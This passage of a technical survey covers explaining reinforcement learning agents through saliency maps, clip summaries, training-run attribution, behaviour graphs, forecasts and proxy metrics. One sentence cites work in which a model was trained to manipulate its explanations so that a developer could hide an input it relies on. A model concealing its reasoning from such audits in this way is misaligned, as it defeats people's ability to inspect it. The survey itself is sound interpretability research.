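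A method that passes the test may still be misleading, since the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Failing isn't conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the result depends on the images used. They built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed.

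Huber and colleagues applied the test to perturbation maps of DQN agents, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They compared five methods, including SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, both described in the previous section. Of the other three, occlusion covers a small square with a single colour and records the fall in the Q-value. RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results, and LIME fits a linear model to the effects of removing segments of the picture.

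Most of the maps changed about as much as those from the best methods for classifiers. The exception was the blur method, whose maps depended only weakly on the output layer, which turns what the network has detected into Q-values for the actions. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Covering regions with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The weakness was therefore in the scoring formula, which Puri and colleagues had already criticised for mixing all the actions together.

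LIME also appeared to do badly on one of three similarity measures, but probably for a harmless reason. It divides a given screen into the same segments whatever the network's weights are, so the edges in its maps stay in the same places.

### Restoring the screen piece by piece

Huber and colleagues used an insertion test to check whether a map ranks the inputs correctly. The test starts with a fully covered screen and restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, beginning with those the map ranks highest. It records the agent's output after each step. If the ranking is correct, the output should rise early, so the score is the area under the curve of output against pixels restored. A deletion test instead removes the highest-ranked pixels from the real screen. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to the way perturbation maps are made.

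The result depends on what values the covered inputs contain. In state A of the aircraft encounter, the intruder is 100 feet above and 20 seconds away, and the value of descending is 0.9. A map of these two inputs can rank either altitude or time first. The table gives the value of descending with both inputs covered, after restoring one, and after restoring both.

| Starting values | Altitude restored first | Time restored first | Higher average |
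|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0, τ = 0 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | −0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | time first |
| h = −600, τ = 10 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 | altitude first |

The agent and the state are the same in both rows, but the test favours opposite maps.

Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test with two coverings, black and random noise. They recorded both the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage over the average of all actions, which is more informative about the choice itself. The results for Pacman include maps made of random numbers for comparison, and higher values are better.

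| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random numbers | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

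Occlusion with black has the best result in the first column but does worse than random numbers in the third. Changing the square from black to grey reverses this. Results also varied widely between states. The 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, none of the methods in the main comparison beat random numbers on advantage with noise, though occlusion with grey and SARFA with blur later did.

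The best method also depended on the output being explained, with SARFA generally best for the advantage and occlusion for the Q-value. In Pacman, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, but the other methods' maps often did. This makes sense, because the score indicates how well the game is going but isn't needed for choosing a move.

They conclude that no method answers the general question of which region mattered most. In Pacman, where the background is black, SARFA with black circles answers the narrower question of which objects' presence affected the choice of action. They advise researchers to choose the question first, then search systematically for settings that suit it. Adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable favors maps that match the researcher's expectations.

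### Screens the agent never meets

The colour of a square matters so much because training adjusts a network's outputs for the screens the agent encounters. Screens of random noise and ghosts under grey squares never occur in Pacman, so training doesn't ensure that the network's outputs for them are meaningful. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely covered screen a higher value than the real one.

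*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes the same problem for classifiers. If a classifier tends to call any picture with many black pixels a dog, an explanation that blacks out parts of a dog picture will partly reflect that tendency. The paper also cites an experiment in which Slack and colleagues manipulated explanations by training a model that differed from the original only on unrealistic inputs. A developer could use the same method to hide an input that the model relies on.

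Insertion tests have the same weakness, because nearly every screen between the first and the last is unrealistic. A saliency map made by covering parts of the screen with black squares may do well on a test that also covers parts in black only because both show the network the same kind of impossible screen.

One remedy is to fill in hidden inputs only with values that fit the visible ones, as Beechey and colleagues do for Shapley values. But an input the agent doesn't use can then get credit because it correlates with one the agent does use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that ignores unrealistic inputs and resists this kind of manipulation, but finds that the scores become less accurate about what causes the output.

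Even a correctly drawn screen may never occur when an agent follows its policy. Toybox can draw a proper Amidar screen with the score counting down from 3,000, but the score never does this in an ordinary game. The agent's poor play there may be partly due to the unfamiliar screen. Moving an enemy a few squares is a fairer test because such positions are much more likely to occur in normal games.

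### Attention trajectories

Atrey and colleagues regard saliency maps as a way of finding hypotheses to test by experiment, and did not recommend giving them up. In November 2025, Beylier and colleagues used the maps this way and also addressed another weakness, the habit of drawing conclusions from a few selected frames. Throughout training, they tracked each object's average share of the relevance on their fixed set of 50 screens. They call this share "attention", but it is a property of the map and does not imply anything like human attention.

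The main study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four Atari games. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. In Breakout, under all four algorithms, the shares of the bricks and the score fell and those of the ball and paddle rose before the agents' results improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share climbed to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO.

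If DQN and QR-DQN agents depend more on the bricks than A2C and PPO agents do, changing the bricks should hurt them more. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN's weakness would not have been clear from its returns in the original game, where it scored about 400, as A2C and PPO did.

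One possible cause is that DQN and QR-DQN store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which might give rare arrangements of bricks more influence. With a larger store, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with a small store coped better with recoloured bricks, but the effect was less clear for QR-DQN. Each setting had only three agents.

In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, part of the relevance still fell on that ball. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents 100 trials each in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the rewarding ball, which had the larger share of relevance, but sometimes chased the other. When hitting the second ball did earn a reward, both the relevance and the agents' choices shifted towards it.

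The evidence from a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons is weaker. Most of the relevance fell on the inputs that give the arm's own position, which suggested that the agent had memorised where the buttons were. In agents trained with moving buttons, a larger share fell on the buttons, as expected. But these agents also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than what they relied on. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

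Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient frame, but it keeps any bias in the maps. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share was larger even before training. Comparing one object between agents or over time is therefore safer than comparing a large object with a small one. The 50 screens came from A2C agents, so the other algorithms were judged partly on situations they might not reach. In Breakout, screens from each agent's own play gave the same overall pattern, though the shares differed somewhat in size. Other saliency methods reproduced the high share for the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, but one exaggerated it for PPO and A2C.

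### What a map supports with and without an intervention

A perturbation map alone can show that an output depends on a region. If covering the score in a particular state changes the Q-values, the network isn't ignoring the score, which is useful to know if the engineer never meant the agent to use it. A region left blank on the map may still be important, because a uniform colour or a saturated output can hide its effect. Greydanus and colleagues inferred from a map that a Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". Supporting this would require moving the ball within the game and checking that the paddle's movements stayed the same.

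An intervention only supports claims about how behaviour depends on the thing that changed. Recolouring the bricks showed that those DQN agents needed the bricks to have their usual colour, but not that the agents recognised tunnels or aimed at them. Testing that would require moving the tunnel, keeping the rest of the game as similar as possible, and recording where the agent sends the ball.

Three of the claims in the survey came with a test. For one of them, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their saliency maps that a Pacman agent had memorised its route. They tested this by placing an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating the pellet and carried on with the moves it had learned.

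## Explaining an agent through its trajectories

Someone exposed the agent's memorised route in Pacman by adding a pellet and watching what the agent did. Trajectories can also be explanations by themselves. They record the agent's actual behaviour, so they need no simplified copy of the network and no scores for pixels. But an agent can produce far more play than anyone will watch, and most of it is uneventful. Researchers have made trajectories useful in four ways: selecting short clips, tracing a decision back to the training runs behind it, condensing many runs into a graph, and forecasting what will happen next.

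### Selecting clips with HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the task to scouting in sport, where agencies cut a player's games down to a short video. Their algorithm looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. It defines the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and worst actions available there. For an agent that always takes the action with the largest Q-value, V(s) equals max Q(s, a), so this importance is exactly the weight that VIPER gives a state when it samples examples for a tree.

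The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. At each step, calculate the importance of the current state.
2. Add the state if the summary still has room. If it is full, replace the least important state in it, provided that the new one is more important.
3. Save the states and actions just before and after the chosen state, so that viewers see a clip instead of a still image.
4. Wait a set number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

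Amir and Amir simulated 50 games of Pacman and allowed at most five clips. Each clip had 40 states, including ten after the important state.

In the aircraft encounter, the run from state A reaches its highest importance, 1.0, after eight seconds. The intruder is then 300 feet above and 12 seconds away, and climbing from there would lead to a collision. The agent continues its descent. When it levels off six seconds later, importance is 0.4. A clip of a few seconds around this peak would therefore show when the worst mistake was possible but miss the agent's only change of action.

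Important states also tend to resemble each other. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and contains states A and B. The agent then meets an intruder 550 feet above and 20 seconds away, where holding scores 1.0 and climbing scores 0. HIGHLIGHTS drops A, the less important state, and ends up with two clips of the agent holding below a distant intruder. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary, which is B. It replaces B with the new state and keeps A, so the summary still includes a descent.

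To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They showed 40 people clips of two agents at a time and paid a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game. HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips for only one of the three pairs of agents, but did so for all three in a second experiment with 48 people. The diversity rule helped further with the two agents hardest to tell apart. People's confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had chosen correctly.

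### Critical states and other rankings

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. They subtract the average Q-value from the largest and keep the states where the difference exceeds a threshold. One could also subtract the second-largest Q-value, which gives the cost of narrowly missing the best action. The three measures rank the states of the encounter differently:

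| State | Largest minus smallest | Largest minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

HIGHLIGHTS' measure ranks B first because climbing there would be disastrous. But descending in B loses only 0.1, the same as a manoeuvre in C, so the last measure ranks A first and ties B with C. B is more useful for someone worried about a fault that could trigger any action, and A for someone who wants to know where even a slightly worse choice would do harm.

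Amir and Amir warn that their measure depends on which actions are available, including ones the agent would never consider. If the ownship could also climb at 300 feet per second, the importance of C would rise from 0.1 to 1.1, the highest of the three, even though the agent would behave the same way in C. The importance would rise because two seconds of that climb would take the ownship into the intruder.

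For agents that output probabilities, Huang and colleagues offer a definition that needs no Q-values: a state is critical if the policy's entropy is low, meaning that the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if the agent is less decisive when the choice matters less, so they trained their agents with a method that rewards random behaviour where it does little harm. In practice, they still found the definition based on Q-values more reliable. The agent in the encounter always picks one action with certainty, so its entropy is zero everywhere and the entropy definition would count every state as critical.

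They tried it on two simulated driving policies. The policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 steps, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first handled. From 10,000 steps of driving with each policy, they took the most critical 10% of states, grouped these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw these states, random states or a minute of ordinary driving, and then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy.

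An earlier experiment, in which 72 people judged Pong policies, exposed a weakness. Trust fell sharply when a critical state showed a wrong action, but not significantly when a critical state was missing from the set and viewers had to work out for themselves what should have been there.

### Clips on which two agents disagree

Summarizing two agents separately can make them look alike even if one is much better overall. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that both agents may rate the same states as important and act similarly in them, so it selects clips on which they disagree.

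The agent in the encounter and its flawed copy, which levels off whenever six seconds remain, are such a pair. Suppose both fly two runs, one from state A and one that starts with the intruder level and 10 seconds away. Importance, computed from the agent's Q-values, reaches 1.0 in the first run and never exceeds 0.5 in the second. A one-clip summary of either policy therefore comes from the first run, and the two clips are identical. Comparing their actions shows that, with six seconds left in the second run, the agent keeps descending while the copy levels off.

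Disagreement clips don't show faults that the agents share. Both agents here hold when the intruder is dead ahead with two seconds left, so that state would never appear in the clips.

Robots with continuous controls are also harder to compare, because two agents will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that earlier methods for selecting clips relied on a discrete set of actions. Huang and colleagues addressed this by dividing the steering range into 200 steps.

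### What a selection of clips leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values to choose which states to show people. These values are least accurate for poorly trained agents, whose faults people most need to find. In the encounter, every measure in the table above is zero when the intruder is dead ahead and two seconds away, so this state, which VIPER never samples, would also be the last to enter a summary. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgments of several agents, which would help unless they all misjudged the same states.

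A summary of important moments also leaves out routine ones. If an agent climbed instead of holding in every state like C, each needless manoeuvre would reduce the return by only 0.1. None would appear in the summary, though a pilot would put up with them on every flight. Viewers also can't tell from the clips how often each situation occurs. Some participants in the Pacman experiments justified their choice by a single event that may have been rare, such as an agent being nearly cornered.

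Other selection rules might fill some of these gaps. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests six criteria separately and together to see what each reveals about an agent. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) chooses examples so that a viewer can work out the agent's reward function. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) scores whole trajectories instead of single states.

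Even a well-chosen clip shows what the agent did but not why. Someone who watches only the run from state A can't determine whether the agent levels off because of the altitude or the time, and neither could CART. Researchers have therefore paired clips with saliency maps, while *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) pairs them with Q-values broken down by source of reward. A second clip, chosen to distinguish between altitude and time as the reason, would often help more.

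Selecting trajectories also can't reveal behavior that never occurred in the simulations. If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 runs on average, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ordinary runs are even less informative about conditions the agent didn't meet in training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories* describes a method that steers the agent into unfamiliar states and shows what it does there. In a user study, this method improved people's scores on one of two tasks. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers have applied to aircraft collision avoidance, searches for failures directly.

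### Tracing a decision to past training runs

Trajectories can also explain where a behaviour came from. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest set of training runs whose removal would have changed how the agent acted. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs without trying actions itself.

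The encounter is a small example of this idea. With six seconds left, CART's tree continued the descent only when its training data included ten examples from a second run, so one can attribute that decision to those examples.

Leaving out every possible set of runs would take far too long, so Deshmukh and colleagues remove whole clusters:

1. Feed each run through a sequence model, a network of the kind used for text, and average its outputs into one list of numbers.
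2. Group runs with similar lists into clusters.
3. Combine the lists of all the runs into a single description of the dataset, and do the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. Retrain the agent from scratch without each cluster, keeping all other settings the same.
5. In the state to be explained, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original's. If several tie, choose the cluster whose removal changed the description of the dataset least.

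The method requires one full training run per cluster, which meant eight to ten extra agents in each of the main experiments. Once those agents are trained, explaining another decision takes little computation. In a small grid world with 60 recorded runs, the method attributed a move to the right partly to a run that had never passed through the agent's square, a link that a saliency map of the current state could not have shown.

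The results for the Atari game Seaquest are much less convincing. Whichever of the eight clusters Deshmukh and colleagues removed, the retrained agent chose a different action in 90% to 94% of states, compared with 2% to 14% in the grid world. Since removing any cluster changed the action in most states, a changed action is weak evidence that a particular cluster caused the original one. Retraining on the full dataset with a different random seed would show how much of the change comes from retraining itself. The two clusters credited with the most decisions (31% and 26%) were also the two whose removal changed the dataset's description least, and the tie-break favours such clusters. Removing either one slightly raised the estimated return.

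Deshmukh and colleagues also trained Seaquest agents with a second algorithm, obtained similar attributions, and took this as a sign that the method is reliable. But they report the same rates of changed actions for both algorithms in all eight clusters, to four decimal places. Separately trained agents are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

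In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work. The main claims mostly held in the grid world, but in the other environments the clusters had no clear meaning. They also could not confirm the result of the original study of ten people, who had picked the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time.

Part of the problem may be that one long run contains several behaviours. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the Seaquest runs into pieces of 30 steps, a length they chose partly to suit the sequence model. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for segments that each contain one behaviour and attributes actions to those segments. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory explanations to agents with several objectives.

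Most agents in this report learned online, from their own attempts, which makes removing a run harder to define. Without that run, the agent would have learned something different, acted differently and collected different runs from then on. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) therefore defines attribution locally, as the effect of training data on the agent at a given stage of learning.

### Condensing runs into a graph

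A graph can summarise hundreds of runs at once. Each node is an abstract state, meaning a group of similar states, and each arrow gives an action and the probability that it leads to another node. CAPS, a method that *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) builds on, clusters up to 500 recorded steps. It labels each node in English using user-supplied conditions, such as "close to an obstacle".

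For the run from state A, one node could be "gap under 450 feet" and another "gap of 450 feet or more". The agent spends 14 seconds in the first node and then moves to the second. Of the 14 transitions out of states in the first node, 13 lead back to it, so the graph gives a 93% chance of staying and a 7% chance of leaving. If these were the odds for each second, the agent would have a 23% chance of still being in the first node after 20 seconds, but it always leaves after 14. The full state contains the exact altitude, but the node doesn't include it, so the next node no longer depends only on the present one.

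Unlike CAPS, xSRL shows how dangerous each node is. It uses two value functions, trained after the agent's own training ends. One estimates future reward, and the other estimates future violations of safety constraints, such as hitting a wall. Each node displays the average of each estimate over its states. If a separate safety policy can overrule the agent, the arrows also show whether the agent or the safety policy usually chose the action.

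Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find and repair weaknesses in an agent that steers around obstacles. They identified the nodes with the highest estimated risk and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. At a 50% attack rate, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. They then added a shield. When an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the shield replaces it with one from a safety policy. The best of the three safety methods they tried made the attack nearly harmless.

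The graph describes the agent only roughly. Its predicted action matched the agent's in 63% of steps under normal conditions, 43% under attack and only 32% to 34% for the three agents with safety methods. By comparison, Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees for drones matched their networks in 97.9% of states. Shefin and colleagues claim an error of less than 33.5% in the risk estimates, but only one of their five agents had an error that low. The errors for the other four range from 43% to 63%.

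The explanations were also tested on 270 people, who predicted what an agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They then picked the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for the three safety methods.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk values only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
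| Graph only (CAPS) | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with values (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but most of the improvement came from the graph. Adding the values gained about four percentage points for protected agents and nothing for unprotected ones, where understanding the risk matters most. The last column is also hard to interpret because participants had watched videos of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding.

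### Forecasting what comes next

The simplest way to forecast an agent's behaviour is to store many runs, find the stored state most similar to the current one, and play back what happened next. This requires no further training and shows real behaviour, but similar states can lead to different actions. For example, if the intruder is 10 feet below the ownship, the closest recording may have it 10 feet above, so the video would show a descent when the agent is about to climb.

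Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, forecast rewards instead. A Q-value adds up all future rewards and so hides when they arrive. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. Split by time step, they are very different:

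- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The total reward is the same, and the drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

To get such lists for Atari games, Towers and colleagues gave a DQN one output for each of the next 40 rewards and another for everything after that. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value. In Space Invaders, the network predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as the agent can shoot an alien. Its predictions were fairly certain about the timing of the next two rewards and much less so about later ones. An ordinary saliency map of the Q-value blends the features that matter for near and distant rewards. Grad-CAM maps of single rewards separated them in Breakout, highlighting the ball for the next step's reward and giving the bricks more weight for a reward 40 steps away.

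An existing agent has to be retrained to produce these forecasts, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The retrained agents played about as well as the originals. But as with a distilled tree, the forecasts explain the agent in use only if the retrained network replaces the original.

Events are often more informative than rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that an event, such as running out of fuel, will occur exactly h steps after a given action if the agent follows its policy from then on. The method learns the expected number of times the event occurs within h steps and within h − 1 steps, and subtracts the second from the first. It can learn from runs of another policy that explores more widely, so it also covers actions the agent would not choose.

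In the encounter, a forecast of this kind corrects a false impression left by the Q-value formula, which assumes that the agent continues whichever action it starts. If the agent climbed for just one second in state A and then returned to its policy, it would descend and still level off 450 feet below the intruder, but after 16 seconds instead of 14.

Ruggeri and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated taxi that burns one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi is forecast to pick up its passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. Comparing the two forecasts reveals a threshold in the policy that the Q-values don't show. In another state, the agent's preferred move had about an even chance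 of leaving it without fuel six steps later. Refuelling first was about as risky and took longer, so the choice was reasonable under the reward it had learned from. A designer seeing this forecast might still decide to penalise an empty tank more heavily.

The taxi task is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the agent's forecasts against them. They call the forecasts reliable because the mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event. But that average includes many steps at which an event is almost impossible and therefore easy to predict. The largest error in the probability of running out of fuel was 0.17 for actions the agent chose and 0.34 for actions it didn't choose. Explaining why the agent chose one action over another depends on the forecasts for the actions it didn't choose. In a larger task, nobody could calculate the true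 probabilities to find such errors.

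## Measuring explanations without human participants

Ruggeri and colleagues could check their taxi forecasts because the task was small enough to calculate the true probabilities. For most agents, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so researchers compute proxy scores instead. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but researchers seldom use them to compare methods. Of the 238 works on explaining agents that Saulières counts, only 55 compare their explanations with another method's.

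### Six criteria and where they apply

| Criterion | What a program computes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of states in which the copy picks the network's action | Trees, and graphs that predict actions |
| Return lost | The network's average return minus the copy's, when the copy acts | Trees that could replace the network |
| Size and depth | Number of nodes and levels, or of clips | Mainly trees |
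| Stability | Similarity of the explanations after a small change to the input | Mainly saliency maps |
| Coverage | Share of the agent's situations or actions that the explanation includes | Clips and graphs |
| Computing time | Time to build the explainer and to explain one decision | All three families |

A saliency map doesn't predict actions, so it can't have fidelity in this sense. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual substitute, in which researchers remove the inputs that the map marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls, or remove all the others and expect little change. The same test works for states that a trajectory method marks as critical. When inputs are removed, the result depends on what replaces them, as it does in insertion tests. Saulières also describes a test by Wäldchen and colleagues in which an agent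 plays Connect Four while seeing only the squares that an explanation marks as important. An explanation is considered better if the agent wins more games with it.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) extends fidelity to explanations that don't output actions. An evaluator treats the explanation as a hypothesis about the model and uses it to predict what the model will do in unseen states. The benchmark has 41 scenarios. A score such as 0.46 is useful only for comparing methods under the same evaluator, and doesn't mean that 46% of the statements are true. An explanation could score well by predicting very little, so the paper reports informativeness alongside the score.

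Stability is easy to misread, since a saliency map that highlighted the same pixels in every state would be perfectly stable but useless. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures stability by running the same explainer ten times on one input and averaging the correlations between the results, which detects random variation in the method. Changing the input slightly instead tests how sensitive the explanation is to the input, and a correct explanation can change abruptly. In the aircraft encounter, with the intruder 100 feet above, the value of descending stops rising once the aircraft are 16 seconds apart, because the separation then reaches 500 feet. The gradient for time is 0.05 per second just below that point and zero just above it, so the map correctly differs between the two sides.

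### A tree that agrees 97% of the time and fails in every conflict

Suppose a test set for the encounter contains 100 states, of which 94 are like C, 3 like B and 3 like A. The agent descends in the states like A and holds in all the others. A tree with a single leaf, "hold", agrees with the agent in 97 states. No tree is smaller or faster, and its output never changes when the input changes slightly. But in the three conflicts, the states like A, an aircraft following this tree would stay level and pass 100 feet from the intruder.

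Another copy descends correctly in the states like A but also descends needlessly in three of the states like C, and its fidelity is also 97%. Weighting each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, as VIPER does, can distinguish the two copies. The weights are 0.7 for states like A, 0.9 for those like B and 0.1 for those like C, and they add up to 14.2 over the 100 states.

| Copy | Fidelity | Fidelity where the agent descends | Return lost over the 100 states | Weighted fidelity |
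|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 97% | 0% | 2.1 | 85% |
| Descends needlessly three times | 97% | 100% | 0.3 | 98% |

Always holding loses seven times as much return. Its weighted fidelity of 85% might still look decent, because the 94 quiet states carry two-thirds of the total weight even at 0.1 each. The problem is clearest in the middle column, which needs no Q-values, so fidelity should be reported for each action separately.

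Fidelity also depends on which states are in the test set. With equal numbers of A, B and C, the fidelity of the copy that always holds would drop from 97% to 67%, though the copy is unchanged. No version of fidelity can reveal a fault that the copy shares with the agent. For example, the agent and the copy both hold when the intruder is directly ahead with two seconds left, so adding such states to the test set would raise the copy's plain fidelity and leave its weighted fidelity unchanged.

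The losses in the table reflect only one wrong action per state. Return lost when the tree flies whole encounters also reflects what happens after a mistake, so it is the better test of a tree that will replace the network. It is a poor test of a tree meant to describe the network, because a tree can earn as much return as the network while acting differently.

Coverage has a similar weakness. A clip of a state like C represents 94% of the test states but shows only one of the two actions the agent takes in them. A clip of a state like A represents 3% of the test states and shows the descent. A coverage figure therefore means little without a statement of what was counted.

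### Forty thousand policies as plain code

Size and computing time are also popular measures of simulatability, which is how easily a person can work through a model by hand to get its output. Measuring simulatability directly requires human participants, and recruiting them is slow and expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested the extent to which a computer can replace them in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*.

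They took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small networks, in 15 versions of different sizes. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object coordinates as inputs. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 of them for the classic control problems.

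Kohler and colleagues distinguish between working out a single action and reading the whole policy. For the first they measure inference time, the time a computer takes to choose an action, and for the second the policy's size in bytes. A large tree can still have a short inference time, because each decision follows only one path. The exact tree for the encounter has four tests, but state C needs only one, B two and A all four. Over the 100 states above, the average is 1.12 tests. Average inference time would therefore make this tree look barely harder than a single test, although anyone checking a conflict has to work through all four.

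Software libraries do many multiplications in one optimised operation, so timing policies that run on them would be misleading. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python code that carries out one step after another. A linear policy for driving a car up a hill, for example, becomes three weighted sums of position and speed, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

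After unfolding, trees were simpler than networks when measured by inference time, but a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No kind of policy had the best balance between simplicity and return on every task. By both measures, a small network had the best balance for the lunar lander, and a tree had the best balance for Pong.

Simpler policies didn't always have lower returns. Policies for the lunar lander could become simpler up to a point without scoring lower, and in Pong only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. But none of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the simplicity scores from task features, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the feature importance in predicting inference time and 36% in predicting policy size.

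They also compared their measures with the time software needs to verify a policy. For each task they generated 500 random questions about whether the policy could ever choose certain actions in certain states, and timed the cases where the software proved that the policy couldn't. Verification time rose steeply with both inference time and size. This check covers only networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. It therefore supports using the measures to rank networks against each other, but not against trees.

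Kohler and colleagues compared 40,000 policies by inference time and size, without having anyone read them. They argue that these measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. Inference time does favour trees, but size sometimes favours networks, and the user studies they cite on this point were about classifiers. Inference time can also understate how hard a policy is for a person to follow, because a processor multiplies two decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, while a person takes much longer to multiply them. Neither measure reflects whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. The tree that always holds would score very well on both, so the scores are of little use without the policy's return.

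Kohler and colleagues note that they did not study how much easier a formula becomes when most of its weights are zero, and that a policy with loops could change size from one step to the next when unfolded. A person may also have to follow a policy through a whole episode instead of one decision. Adding up inference time over episodes gave the same trade-offs, but the total also depends on how long the policy takes to finish the task.

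### When two criteria rank explanations in opposite order

Even criteria meant to measure the same property can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three common criteria for classifiers can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Two of the criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are based on the inputs that an explanation identifies as important. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score remains when only those inputs are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when they are removed.

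A hypothetical agent shows how the conflict arises. It has two sensors for the intruder's altitude but needs only one. Its score for descending is 0.6 if at least one sensor reports a conflict, plus 0.4 if there is time to manoeuvre. In a conflict with time to manoeuvre, the score is 1.

| Input named by the explanation | Score with only this input | Score without this input |
|---|---|---|
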